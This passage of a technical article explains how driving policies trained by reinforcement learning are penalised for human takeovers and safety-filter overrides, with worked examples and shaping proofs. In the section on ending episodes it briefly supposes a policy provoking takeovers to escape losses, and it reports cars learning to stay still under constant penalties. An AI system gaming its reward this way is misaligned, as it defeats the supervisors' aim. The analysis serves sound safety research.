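# Penalising safety interventions in the training of self-driving policies

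## Learned driving policies and the people and systems that override them

A driving policy is the rule that turns what a car observes into steering, braking and acceleration. Engineers can write this rule by hand or have the car learn it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. A half-trained policy makes dangerous mistakes, so a person or an automatic safety system is ready to replace its actions. Each replacement is called an intervention. Some researchers reduce the policy's reward whenever an intervention occurs in training. This intervention penalty is meant to teach the car to drive in ways that don't require interventions. However, a car with fewer interventions doesn't necessarily drive better, and if it does, the penalty isn't necessarily the reason.

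### One car on one road

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) taught a two-seat electric Renault Twizy to follow the lane on a 250-metre stretch of road. A safety driver watched from inside the car, ready to take control. They present the Twizy as the first real car driven by deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks).

At every time step the policy receives a *state*, a description of the situation. On the Twizy, the state was the image from a single roof camera plus the car's speed and steering angle. A state should contain everything from the past that affects what happens next. One camera frame does not, but Kendall and colleagues judged it good enough for lane keeping. The policy then outputs an *action*, which on the Twizy was a steering angle and a target speed. An ordinary controller adjusted the throttle to reach that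 speed.

The only reward was forward speed, so the rewards over a run, or *episode*, added up to the distance covered. An episode ended when the car had left its lane beyond recovery and the safety driver took the wheel. The driver then put the car back in the middle of the lane for another try.

The *task reward* is the reward for the driving itself, and it usually has more terms. In *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021) simulated a left turn into traffic that does not yield. They gave the car 10 points for completing the turn and subtracted 10 for a collision. At every step they also subtracted the difference between its speed and 5 metres per second.

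A policy that maximised only the next reward would speed up into a bend. The learner therefore maximises a sum of future rewards, in which a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks each reward the further off it lies:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

This is the *value of a state*: the discounted reward that the car can expect if it starts in state $s$ and follows the policy $\pi$ from there. The *value of an action* is the same sum for a car that takes action $a$ first, whatever the policy would have chosen, and follows the policy afterwards:

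$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma V^{\pi}(s_1)\right]$$

An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats in value, whatever state the car starts from.

Kendall and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.9. Suppose the car earns one point for each step it drives. If nobody ever stops it, its state is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Twenty steps before a takeover the state is worth 8.8, and five steps before, 4.1. Suppose the car is now drifting towards the verge and the safety driver will take over after five more steps. Steering back is worth 10 if the road beyond is clear, compared with 4.1 for drifting on. The policy loses the points it would have earned after the takeover, so it already has a reason to steer back without an explicit penalty. An explicit penalty adds a number chosen by the designer to that loss.

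The discount factor also sets how far back from a takeover the blame reaches. At 0.9, a loss ten steps ahead counts for about a third of its size and a loss fifty steps ahead for half a per cent. With steps of a tenth of a second, as in the simulated left turn, fifty steps are five seconds, and a bad decision at a junction can easily take that long to play out. (A factor of 0.99 would keep about 60 per cent.)

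The policy starts without these values and has to estimate them. In the Twizy, one neural network, the critic, learned to estimate $Q$ from recorded steps, while another, the actor, learned to output the action with the highest estimated $Q$. Random noise added to the actor's output made the car try actions not yet estimated to be the best. Kendall and colleagues had to weigh the usefulness of this *exploration* against the comfort of the person in the driver's seat.

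### Takeovers, requests and overrides

The Twizy's safety driver decided alone when to step in. Takeovers of this kind also happen on city streets. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 2,843 disengagements (switches from automated to human control) in Beijing and Guangzhou. In one recurring case, a cyclist rushes across an intersection despite an oncoming car. A driver who sees the cyclist and doubts that the car will slow down takes over without being asked.

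Sometimes the car asks the driver to take over. On a motorway, for example, it may reach a construction site where the lane markings run out, which is outside the conditions the system was designed for. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) describes what happens next. The system issues a takeover request and begins a fallback action such as slowing down. The driver, who may be watching a film or using a phone, looks up and makes a first deliberate input, which studies commonly define as about two degrees of steering or a tenth of the brake pedal's travel. The time from request to input is called the takeover time. It averaged 1.14 seconds over 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, compared with 2.72 seconds in a wider body of studies whose means ranged from 0.69 to almost 20 seconds. Such a request need not reflect any fault in the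 earlier driving, since a change in the road can trigger it.

Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, classify switches between driver and automation by whether the situation requires them, who starts them and who has control afterwards. This separates optional from mandatory takeovers by the driver. A driver who wants to drive for a while and one who must act to avoid a crash both switch the car from automated to manual control. Both events are disengagements, or takeovers, so a penalty based only on the switch treats them the same.

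The driver never gets control in a *safety override*, so it does not fit a scheme that classifies switches between driver and automation. A *safety filter*, or shield, checks each action that the policy proposes and substitutes a safer one if the check fails. For example, a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), and its filter assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared, which gives a stopping distance of 18.75 metres. A stationary lorry is 20 metres ahead, and the policy proposes to hold the car's speed for another tenth of a second. That would leave only 18.5 metres, so the filter rejects the proposal and brakes. A moment later the policy may propose braking itself, in which case the filter allows it, and the passengers may never know that the filter overrode the policy.

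Filter interventions and human takeovers differ as training data. A filter can act at every step, using a rule its designer can inspect. A human takeover lasts until the person hands control back, and it comes without a stated reason. The controller that acts during either kind of intervention, human or automatic, is the *backup policy*, and its actions affect the learner's next observations.

### Why researchers train on interventions

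Crashes are the clearest evidence of bad driving, but they are too harmful to collect in large numbers. An intervention usually comes before a crash. In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) ran a small wheeled robot along sidewalks while a person followed with a remote control. The person switched off the robot's autonomy when it had failed or was about to fail, which meant hitting an obstacle, driving into the street or turning into a driveway. Some of these disengagements therefore came after a bump. A small robot can survive that, but in a car the supervisor has to intervene before the collision.

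The data also take no extra effort to collect, because anyone who tests a robot or a car under supervision already has someone in place to intervene. Kahn and colleagues needed only the camera images, the commanded actions and a record of whether the autonomy was on. In six hours and 17.4 kilometres of driving, they collected 1,926 disengagements, about one every nine metres. Disengagements become rarer as the policy improves, which leaves less data to train on. Zhou and colleagues cite an average of 47,000 kilometres per disengagement for automated vehicles in the United States, and they list the scarcity of such cases among the obstacles to training on them.

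Kahn and colleagues seem to have been most interested in how the supervisor's behaviour defines the task. Their method has no separate reward for staying on the sidewalk; it learns which actions lead to disengagements and avoids them. Someone had to think of each term in the left-turn reward, by contrast, and none covers forcing another driver to brake hard. A human supervisor who dislikes such a manoeuvre can stop it even if nobody has written a rule against it. Kendall and colleagues similarly object that a system trained with a reward based on distance from the lane centre can be only as good as the reward designer's intuition.

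Other work starts from the supervisor's workload. *HAIM-DRL* (2024) and *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) both introduce a mild penalty to relieve the human mentor who would otherwise have to keep correcting the car. (In the latter the mentor is a hybrid of human and automatic control.)

### The assumption underneath

Treating an intervention as evidence against the policy means assuming that people and filters intervene when, and only when, the policy drives badly.

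In their left-turn study, Wu and colleagues explicitly assume that participants intervene only when the policy behaves unfavourably, because a person has no need to guide a policy that is already driving well. Kahn and colleagues implicitly assume the converse, that the supervisor catches every fault that matters. They build on the idea that a robot will perform the task if it avoids disengagement, which would not hold if the supervisor missed such faults.

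*False interventions* are interventions that no fault in the driving caused. In an early case, the Twizy's run had to stop when other drivers on the road wanted to get past, as they sometimes did. Kendall and colleagues gave the safety driver an "undo" command that discarded the episode and restored the policy to its earlier state. Zhou and colleagues report that some drivers casually intervene for a while. In *Interactive Double Deep Q-network* (2025), experts corrected the steering at regular intervals, for a fixed number of steps and up to a total cap, regardless of how well the policy was driving. The reward in that study sensibly contains no term for interventions.

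Filters also produce false interventions. If the brakes in the lorry example can actually slow the car at 8 metres per second squared, it needs only about 14 metres to stop, so the override at 20 metres led to a penalty even though the car still had room to stop.

Missed faults are harder to notice because they leave no event behind. Lu and colleagues cite repeated findings that humans are not good at supervisory tasks and cannot stay vigilant for long. Supervisors also have different standards, so a nervous one and a relaxed one would give the same policy different penalties for the same drive. In *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021), Wu, Huang and colleagues let participants take the steering wheel whenever they felt it necessary, and modelled the takeover as a random event that depends on what the person observes.

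Zhou and colleagues note that the root cause of a failure may lie well before the takeover. They therefore search back through the recording for the first moment at which another road user moved in a way unlike anything in the policy's training history. If they find such a moment, they treat it as the start of the cause; if not, they class the takeover as casual and drop it. This removes some false interventions, but it would also discard a takeover that rescued a policy driving badly in ordinary traffic, because no other road user would have moved unusually.

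### Penalty, correction and count

A takeover also includes the human's own driving, which many methods train the policy to copy. Wu and colleagues call the act of taking control the *intervention* and the driving that follows the *demonstration*. *DTCCL* (2025), a method for automated buses, stores each disengagement as a pair consisting of the situation and the human action that differed from the policy's. The simplest way to learn from such pairs is behaviour cloning, which adjusts the policy to reduce the squared difference $\|\pi(s) - a\|^2$ between its action and the human's.

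A policy that copies human corrections learns which steering angle to choose, while one that is penalised for interventions learns only that its behaviour led to trouble and has to find something better by trial and error. However, the penalised policy is not limited by the human's skill, whereas a policy that only imitates experts can hardly surpass them, as Wu and colleagues point out in the steering-wheel study.

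Copying alone has another weakness. According to *HAIM-DRL*, a policy whose human helper may take over without limit risks becoming dependent on that help and failing once the human is gone. This could happen because the training data contain few examples of what follows when the policy's mistakes go uncorrected. The risk of dependence is a reason to penalise the takeover as well as copy the correction, as the left-turn study does. Combining the two makes results harder to interpret, because better driving may come from the copied actions, the penalty, or both.

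Developers also count takeovers, and average distance before disengagement is one of the main measures of progress in the field, although Kahn and colleagues call its use for comparison contentious. A count is informative about a policy that has not trained on it. Once the policy loses reward for every intervention, a falling intervention rate shows that training achieved its objective, and the quality of the driving has to be measured separately. Wu and colleagues did this in their training curves by leaving the intervention penalty out of the reported reward and measuring how far the car drove before it finished the task or crashed.

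## How an intervention becomes a penalty

In their left-turn study, Wu and colleagues apply the intervention penalty at a single time step, the one at which the human takes control. The policy trains on the reward

$$r_t^{\text{shaped}} = r_t + r_{\text{pen}} \cdot [\,\Delta_t = 1 \text{ and } \Delta_{t-1} = 0\,]$$

where $r_t$ is the task reward at step $t$. The marker $\Delta_t$ is 1 while the human drives and 0 while the policy drives. The bracket counts as 1 if the condition inside it holds and as 0 otherwise, and the condition holds only at the first step of a takeover. The penalty $r_{\text{pen}}$ is −10, which is also the reward for a collision.

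Suppose the human takes over at the second step of a run and keeps control for three steps. The policy loses 10 points at the second step and nothing at the third and fourth. Wu and colleagues do not penalise the later steps because they result from the human's actions and so are not evidence against the policy. Penalising them could also teach the policy to avoid situations that a competent driver chose, such as when the human has just slowed the car behind a queue.

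The size of the penalty matters only in relation to the task reward. In the left-turn task, the speed term takes 5 points from a stationary car every tenth of a second, so the car loses as much by waiting 0.2 seconds as it does from a takeover. The penalty therefore does little to encourage waiting at the junction. Setting the takeover penalty equal to the collision penalty amounts to assuming that every takeover prevented a collision. If only half did, the takeover penalty is twice the average collision penalty avoided per takeover.

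*Pre-trained Transformer-Enabled Strategies with Human-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same first-step rule for overtaking on a motorway and for a left turn among pedestrians. Other researchers penalise the length of the intervention or the size of the correction.

### Charging by the step or by the correction

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation*, trained a drone to fly between obstacles while an expert stood ready to take over. They subtract a fixed amount $b$ at every step under the expert's control:

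$$r_t^{\text{mix}} = r_t - b\,g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is 1 whenever the expert has control. In simulation, $b$ was 5. A step at the ideal speed towards the goal earned 7 points, so the same step under the expert's control earned 2. The reward for a collision was −25, equal to the total penalty for five steps, or half a second, of expert control.

If the penalty applies at every step, the total depends on how long the expert keeps control. If Wu and colleagues deducted their 10 points at every step of a two-second takeover, the discounted total would be about 128. A cautious supervisor who waits before handing back control would then penalise the policy far more than a quicker one would for the same mistake. But a long takeover is more work for the human, which a single deduction at the start doesn't reflect. A penalty at every step also matches what Wang and colleagues want to reduce, the share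 of steps under expert control.

An automatic filter allows a more informative charge, because it computes its correction. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, write the reward in a general form:

$$r_t^{\alpha} = r_t - \alpha\,P(u_{\text{proposed}}, u_{\text{executed}})$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $P$ compares the action the policy proposed with the action the filter executed. $P$ can be a constant applied whenever the two differ, or the squared distance between them. In experiments with a small quadrotor drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results with the squared distance. Their filter looks for the smallest change that keeps the drone within its limits, so the distance measures how unsafe the proposal was.

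Human corrections may be larger than necessary. A driver who takes over may brake hard when easing off the accelerator would have been enough. The squared distance between the policy's action and the driver's would then partly measure the driver's style.

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, compare the direction of the two actions instead. If $a_n$ is the policy's action and $a_h$ the human's, each written as a pair of numbers for steering and pedal, the cost is

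$$C = 1 - \frac{a_n \cdot a_h}{\|a_n\|\,\|a_h\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two actions. The cost is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. Like Wu and colleagues, Li and colleagues apply it only at the first step of a takeover. *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* uses the same cost and computes it from its hybrid mentor's action.

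The forms can give very different penalties for the same correction. In the cases below, steering is zero, and the pedal value is positive for accelerating and negative for braking.

| Policy's pedal | Replacement pedal | Constant | Squared distance | Cosine cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 2 |
| −0.1 | −1.0 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 |
| +0.05 | −0.05 | 1 | 0.01 | 2 |
| −1.0 | −1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

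When the human brakes fully and the policy barely brakes, the cosine cost is zero because both actions point towards braking. The cost can reach its maximum when the policy is almost coasting but still lightly pressing the accelerator. In the left-turn study, the policy controls only the pedal, so a cosine cost could only be 0 or 2.

The last row shows why Li and colleagues wanted a milder penalty than a constant. People take over with a delay, and by then the policy may already be doing the right thing. A constant penalty would still apply in that case, whereas the penalty would be zero under either measure of difference.

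Li and colleagues also trained a version with a constant cost of 1. The car learned to stay at its starting point and completed none of its test drives, compared with 83 per cent for the cosine version. *HAIM-DRL* reports the same immobility after the same change, and both studies suggest mistimed takeovers as the cause. But Li and colleagues ran the constant version only once, and the change affected the size of the cost as well as its form, since a constant of 1 is much more than the cosine cost of two similar actions. Their method also uses no task reward in training, so the car lost no reward by staying still. Too high a cost could therefore have kept the car from moving even without mistimed takeovers.

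### Ending the episode

A designer can also penalise an intervention without setting a numerical penalty, by ending the episode there, as Kendall and colleagues did with the Twizy. The policy then loses all later reward. In the earlier example of a car earning one point per step, that reward was worth 10 points, and it would be worth 20 with a discount factor of 0.95. On a route with a fixed end, the loss shrinks as the car approaches the finish, so a late takeover is penalised less than an early one for the same mistake.

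Ending the episode at a takeover penalises the policy only if it would otherwise have expected positive reward. In the left-turn task, a car stuck at a standstill has an expected loss of 5 points per step, or a discounted total of 100 points if it never moves. Ending the episode would stop those losses and give the policy an incentive to provoke a takeover. Wu and colleagues avoid this by continuing both the episode and the task reward while the human drives. If the human completes the turn, the recorded rewards include the 10 points for doing so.

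Ending episodes early also poses practical difficulties. Li and colleagues point out that nobody can stop and reset the real world instantly. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues considered ending episodes whenever the drone broke a safety limit, but found that this prevented learning when no filter corrected the actions. The likely reason is that an untrained drone breaks its limits almost immediately, leaving very short episodes to learn from.

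### Assigning the blame

In an intervention, the car carries out a different action from the one the policy proposed. The learner stores each step as a record of the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation. If the penalty is part of the reward, it lowers the estimated value of whichever of the two actions is stored with it.

Suppose a car is closing on the vehicle ahead. The policy outputs a command to accelerate, but the human takes over and brakes. The step earns no task reward, the intervention incurs a penalty of 10 points, and the situation after braking has a discounted value of 8 points.

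Wu and colleagues store the human's action. Their critic, the network that estimates action values, then moves its estimate for braking towards

$$Q(s, \text{brake}) = 0 - 10 + 8 = -2$$

Without the penalty, the target would be 8. The estimate for accelerating does not change directly, because the data contain no record of the car accelerating in this situation. A policy that chose the action with the highest estimated value could therefore avoid braking, as if it were the mistake.

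Wu and colleagues prevent this by training the actor, the network that chooses the actions, only to copy the human on human-driven steps, without using the critic's estimates. The actor therefore learns to brake even though the critic now gives braking a low value. The penalty affects the policy through the steps before the takeover. Arriving in a situation worth −2 is worse than arriving in one worth 8, so the critic lowers its estimates for the actions that brought the car so close. This fits Wu and colleagues' description of the takeover as a sign that the policy should avoid the state.

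Hu and colleagues also store the human's action, but on human-driven steps their actor both copies the human and follows the critic. In the braking example, copying the human encourages the policy to brake, while the critic's penalised estimate discourages braking. Hu and colleagues explain the penalty as a response to a bad action by the policy, yet they store it with the human's action.

The low estimate for braking may not last. Once the policy brakes by itself in the same situation and the human does not intervene, the new records contain braking with no penalty and a target of 8. The critic averages over both kinds of record, so its estimate rises as unpenalised ones accumulate. The reward for braking in the same situation therefore depends on what the policy had proposed, but the records omit that proposal.

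The penalty also interferes with how recorded steps are chosen for learning. Wu and colleagues replay a human-driven step more often if the critic rates the human's action above the policy's. The penalty lowers the rating of the human's action at the first step of a takeover, so this part of the replay rule gives the correction less priority when the policy most needs it.

If the record contains the rejected action instead, the same event gives

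$$Q(s, \text{accelerate}) = 0 - 10 + 8 = -2$$

and braking can keep its value of 8. The critic now favours braking, and an actor that follows it will brake. Once the policy has learned this, the situation is worth 8 again and the earlier actions carry no blame. They carry it permanently only if the human would override every action available by then, in which case the mistake really did come earlier.

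The 8 points in this sum come from the human's braking. Without a human on board, accelerating might have ended in a collision. In this kind of record, only the penalty distinguishes a good action from a bad one that someone else corrected. If the penalty were zero, accelerating and braking would both have an estimated value of 8, since both lead to a braking car. Training would then not favour braking, and the learned policy could fail as soon as the human was gone.

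The same applies to safety overrides. If the policy itself proposes the action that the filter would have substituted, the car moves in exactly the same way and there is no penalty. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore argue that an optimal policy will never propose an action that the filter has to correct, although they add that training is not guaranteed to produce one. They also explain that the learning algorithm restricts which action can be stored. An on-policy algorithm learns only from the current policy's own actions, so it has to store the proposed action. An off-policy algorithm can learn from other controllers too, so it can store either the proposed action or the filter's replacement.

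Li and colleagues charge the rejected action and keep the predicted intervention costs in a separate estimate:

$$Q^{\text{int}}(s_t, a_t) = C(s_t, a_t) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q^{\text{int}}(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})\right]$$

The policy maximises its main value estimate minus the estimated intervention penalty. At every human-driven step, training also lowers the main estimate for the rejected action and raises it for the human's action. The rejected action therefore loses value both because the human preferred another action and because of the penalty. Either could explain an improvement in the policy's driving.

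Wang and colleagues exclude steps under the expert's control from the reward-based part of training. The penalties at those steps still enter the value estimates, so they lower the estimated value of the actions before the takeover. A second term trains the policy to copy the expert during the takeover, because otherwise it would learn nothing about how to fly once it was in trouble.

A late human takeover causes different errors in these designs. Suppose the policy makes a mistake, detects the closing gap and starts to brake just as the human takes over. A design that stores the rejected action with a constant penalty penalises the policy's braking, which would have saved the car. A design that stores the human's action instead penalises the human's braking, although the actor may still copy it. In both cases the mistake happened several steps earlier, and its estimated value falls only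 if the penalty propagates back that far.

### How far back the penalty reaches

Discounting reduces a penalty of 10 to $10\gamma^k$ for an action taken $k$ steps before the takeover. Wu and colleagues use a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.95 and steps of a tenth of a second, so the penalty is about 7.7 for an action half a second before the takeover, 3.6 at two seconds before, and 0.8 at five seconds before.

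This is probably enough for a late reaction to a braking car. But for a mistake made five seconds earlier, such as a poor choice of lane, the penalty can easily be smaller than the error in the value estimates. Keeping it at 7.7 points over five seconds would require a discount factor of about 0.995. The critic would then have to predict much further ahead, where more depends on other road users.

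Discount factors can be compared only when the steps are the same length. With half-second steps, a factor of 0.95 would leave 6 points after five seconds.

These figures assume that the critic has finished learning. In practice, its estimate for each step depends on its estimate for the next, so a takeover affects the estimates for earlier steps only gradually, as the learner replays the recorded drive. Wu and colleagues' method adds another obstacle, because the critic values the step before the takeover using the action that the policy would now choose in the takeover situation, while the penalty is attached to the human's action. In the earlier example, as long as the policy would still accelerate, the penalty on braking lowers the value of the previous step only to the extent that the network gives the two actions similar values. The penalty has its full effect once the policy has learned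 to copy the braking, though by then unpenalised examples of braking may be starting to dilute it.

A penalty that reaches an earlier action changes the policy's choice only if another action would have made the takeover less likely. If the human will take over in half a second whatever the car does, every available action loses the same 7.7 points, so their ranking doesn't change.

### Two ways to merge

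A car has to join a busy road. It can force its way into a gap, which earns 10 points of task reward on average, or wait for a larger one, which earns 7 because of the lost time. The supervisor interrupts 20 per cent of the forced merges and 1 per cent of the patient ones. Ignoring the discount for the moment, a penalty of $p$ points gives the two options these values:

$$\text{force: } 10 - 0.20p \qquad\qquad \text{wait: } 7 - 0.01p$$

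Without a penalty, the policy forces its way in. With a penalty of 10, forcing is worth 8 and waiting 6.9, so the policy still does the same and supervisors see no change. With a penalty of 20, forcing is worth 6 and waiting 6.8, so it waits. The switch comes when the difference in expected penalties exceeds the 3 points of task reward that waiting gives up:

$$0.19p > 3, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{3}{0.19} \approx 15.8$$

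At that point the intervention rate falls from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, and the average task reward falls from 10 to 7. Whether the driving has improved depends on what the supervisor was interrupting. If the forced merges were making other drivers brake hard, the penalty accounts for something important that the task reward omitted. If the merges were merely brisk, the car has become slower and only the supervisor benefits.

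A delay between the decision and the takeover raises the penalty needed to change the car's choice. If the takeover comes two seconds after the car commits to the gap, a discount factor of 0.95 per tenth of a second reduces the penalty's value at the moment of the decision to 36 per cent of its full size. The designer would then need a penalty of about 44, assuming that the 10 and 7 points are already discounted to that moment. A penalty applied at every step can be smaller because it accumulates. If takeovers last two seconds, about 1.2 points per step has the same effect as a single deduction of 15.8.

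The threshold also depends on the supervisor. With the same policy and traffic, a supervisor who interrupts 40 per cent of forced merges lowers it to 7.7 points, and one who interrupts only 5 per cent raises it to 75. False interventions matter most when they interrupt waiting. If the supervisor also interrupts 15 per cent of waits, perhaps because cars are queuing behind, the threshold rises from 15.8 to 60. At 20 per cent, waiting is as likely to be interrupted as forcing the merge, so no penalty will make the car wait.

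## What can be proved about penalised interventions

A large enough intervention penalty can change which policy is best, for example by making a car wait to merge when the task reward alone would favour going. A designer may want this change if the task reward omits something that matters to the supervisor. If the designer trusts the task reward, however, the penalty should speed up learning without changing the best policy. Some penalties provably do this, but the usual intervention penalty does so only under conditions that a real supervisor may not meet.

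### Shaping that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a family of extra rewards that never change the best policy. The designer chooses a *potential* $\Phi$, a function that gives each state a number. Whenever the car moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the extra reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is *potential-based shaping*. For a car with a destination, the potential could be minus the remaining distance, so that the car gains reward by getting closer and loses it by moving away.

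To see why the best policy stays the same, add up the discounted extra rewards over a drive of $T$ steps:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the start and the finish appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel. If the drive goes on indefinitely and the potential stays within limits, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ fades to zero. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends on where the car started and not on anything it did afterwards. Every policy's value changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays best. (If drives come to an end, the same holds as long as the final state has a potential of zero.)

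Extra rewards that don't cancel out can increase the total reward for useless behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that went in circles. A bonus for approaching a goal, with no deduction for moving away, has this effect because part of every lap earns the bonus.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the reward other than adding a potential-based term or multiplying all rewards by a positive number may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer can assume something more about the environment. A penalty that isn't potential-based can still be harmless on a particular road with a particular supervisor, but the designer has to argue this separately, and engineers often don't. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated running humanoid, most successful reinforcement learning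 in robotics has used direct shaping rewards that lack the guarantee.

### The missing refund

In an appendix to their left-turn study, Wu and colleagues offer a proof that their intervention penalty has the potential-based form. They call some states "unacceptable" and assume that the human always takes over when the next state would be one of them. Their potential is zero except in unacceptable states, where it is $r_{\text{pen}}/\gamma$, or about −10.53 with their penalty of −10 and discount factor of 0.95.

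They then check two kinds of move. Going from one acceptable state to another yields 0, and going from an acceptable state to an unacceptable one yields $0.95 \times (-10.53) - 0 = -10$, which equals the penalty. But a car can also go from an unacceptable state to an acceptable one or to another unacceptable one, and for those moves the reward computed from the potential differs from the actual reward.

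| Move | Potential-based reward | Reward actually added |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable to acceptable | 0 | 0 |
| Acceptable to unacceptable | −10 | −10 |
| Unacceptable to unacceptable | +0.53 | 0 |
| Unacceptable to acceptable | +10.53 | 0 |

On leaving an unacceptable state, the car should get a refund of 10.53 points to cancel the penalty and leave the best policy unchanged. If it leaves after one step, the refund is worth $0.95 \times 10.53 = 10$ points at the moment of the penalty. If it stays longer, the small rewards for staying make up for the later refund. The actual reward does not include this refund, so the car permanently loses 10 points.

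The takeover causes a second problem, because the human acts before the car reaches the unacceptable state and usually brings it to an acceptable one instead. The states before and after the takeover then both have a potential of zero, so the formula yields no penalty, but the actual reward still deducts 10 points. Wu and colleagues could avoid this by assigning the nonzero potential to states in which the human has control, since the car does enter those. They would still have to give the policy an offsetting positive reward when the human hands back control.

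The merging car is a counterexample to the theorem. If its supervisor has fixed standards and always takes over when the next state would be unacceptable, the theorem's assumption holds. Forcing a way in still earns 3 points more task reward than waiting, but a 20-point penalty makes waiting the better choice.

Wu and colleagues' theorem requires the human's judgement to be constant, so that the same state is always acceptable or always not. They remark that this is hard to maintain in practice, because a person's judgement varies with their mental and physical condition, different people judge differently, and nobody can accurately identify the states that a neural network distinguishes in images. They are right, but even perfectly steady judgement would not restore the refund.

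The gap in the proof doesn't affect their measured results, but it means the penalty is part of the policy's objective and not just an aid to learning. That seems closer to their purpose, since they want the policy to avoid situations in which humans take over. A properly refunded penalty could help the policy learn sooner what the task reward already favours, but it could not add a lasting incentive to avoid takeovers.

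### If nobody interrupts the best policy

A much simpler condition does protect the best policy, and it needs no potential. Let $W(\pi)$ be the expected discounted task reward of policy $\pi$ when it drives with the supervisor on board. Let $C(\pi)$ be the expected discounted total of its intervention penalties, counted as a positive number. Suppose that $\pi^*$ has the highest task reward of all policies and that the supervisor never interrupts it, so $C(\pi^*) = 0$. Then for any other policy $\pi$,

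$$W(\pi^*) - C(\pi^*) = W(\pi^*) \ge W(\pi) \ge W(\pi) - C(\pi)$$

Penalising the other policies can only put them further behind $\pi^*$, whatever the size of the penalty. This holds even if the supervisor's judgement changes from day to day, provided that the supervisor never objects to $\pi^*$.

The words "with the supervisor on board" matter because a skilled supervisor can raise the task reward of a reckless policy. A car that drives recklessly into junctions and relies on the supervisor to rescue it may travel farther than any policy could without a supervisor. The policy with the highest $W$ would then be one that needs rescuing, and the condition would fail. In that case, few designers would object if the penalty changed which policy was best.

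A small extension covers a supervisor who sometimes does interrupt $\pi^*$. Let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy under the penalised reward. Since $W(\hat\pi) - C(\hat\pi)$ is at least $W(\pi^*) - C(\pi^*)$,

$$W(\pi^*) - W(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi^*) - C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi^*)$$

The penalty can therefore reduce task reward by no more than the best policy's expected penalties. In the merging example with a penalty of 20, forcing incurs 4 points of expected penalties and waiting incurs 0.2, so the loss can be at most the difference, 3.8, and is actually 3. If a supervisor interrupted the best left-turn policy once in fifty runs, Wu and colleagues' 10-point penalty could reduce task reward by at most 0.2 points per run. False interventions loosen this bound only when they interrupt the best policy, so it would be useful to know how often supervisors interrupt very good drivers.

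All of these results use the task reward as the standard for judging policies. If that reward leaves out something important, there is no merit in ensuring that its best policy remains the best after the penalty is added.

### Overrides based on relative risk

The simple condition concerns a perfectly trained policy and leaves open how safely it drives once the supervisor has gone. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, address both issues for automatic overrides. Their method, SAILR, trains a policy behind a safety filter and comes with guarantees for the policy after engineers remove the filter. (If the filter stays on for good, training inside it can be optimal without a penalty.)

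The filter needs a backup policy $\mu$ that is probably safe from the starting position. It doesn't have to be good at the task, so a controller that simply brakes to a standstill might do. The filter also needs an estimate $\bar Q(s,a)$ of the risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and leaving the rest to the backup policy. Here risk means the probability of ending up in an unsafe state, with later failures discounted. The filter compares this risk with that of letting the backup policy act at once:

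$$\bar A(s,a) = \bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu)$$

If the difference exceeds a threshold $\eta$, the filter overrides the policy's action. This kind of difference is called an *advantage*, though here it measures extra risk.

Suppose the filter overrides an action when its risk exceeds that of the backup policy's action by more than 0.05. A car approaching a junction proposes to hold its speed, at a risk of 0.09, while braking now has a risk of 0.02. The difference is 0.07, so the filter brakes. Later the car is sliding on black ice, where its proposal has a risk of 0.62 and the backup policy's braking has a risk of 0.60. Braking would reduce the risk by only 0.02, so the filter allows the proposal. A filter that overrode every action with a risk above 0.05 would intervene constantly on the ice and leave the policy no chance to find a better action. Wagener and colleagues chose the relative rule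 for this reason.

Training then repeats a cycle. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm supplies a policy, and the car drives with the filter on. If the filter overrides an action, the backup policy takes the real car to safety, but the learner's record ends with the rejected action, a reward of −1 and a final state in which the car earns no further reward. The learner improves the policy on these records as if they were complete drives. The new data can also improve the risk estimate.

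The learner is therefore solving a *surrogate problem*, in which every override ends the episode. Rewards in the original problem lie between 0 and 1 per step, so ending early never saves the car from future losses, whereas it would for a car stuck at the left turn. At a discount factor of 0.99, a perfect drive is worth $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ points. Most of the deterrent comes from lost future reward, which can reach 100 points for an override near the start, in addition to the 1-point penalty.

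### How much reward the policy can lose

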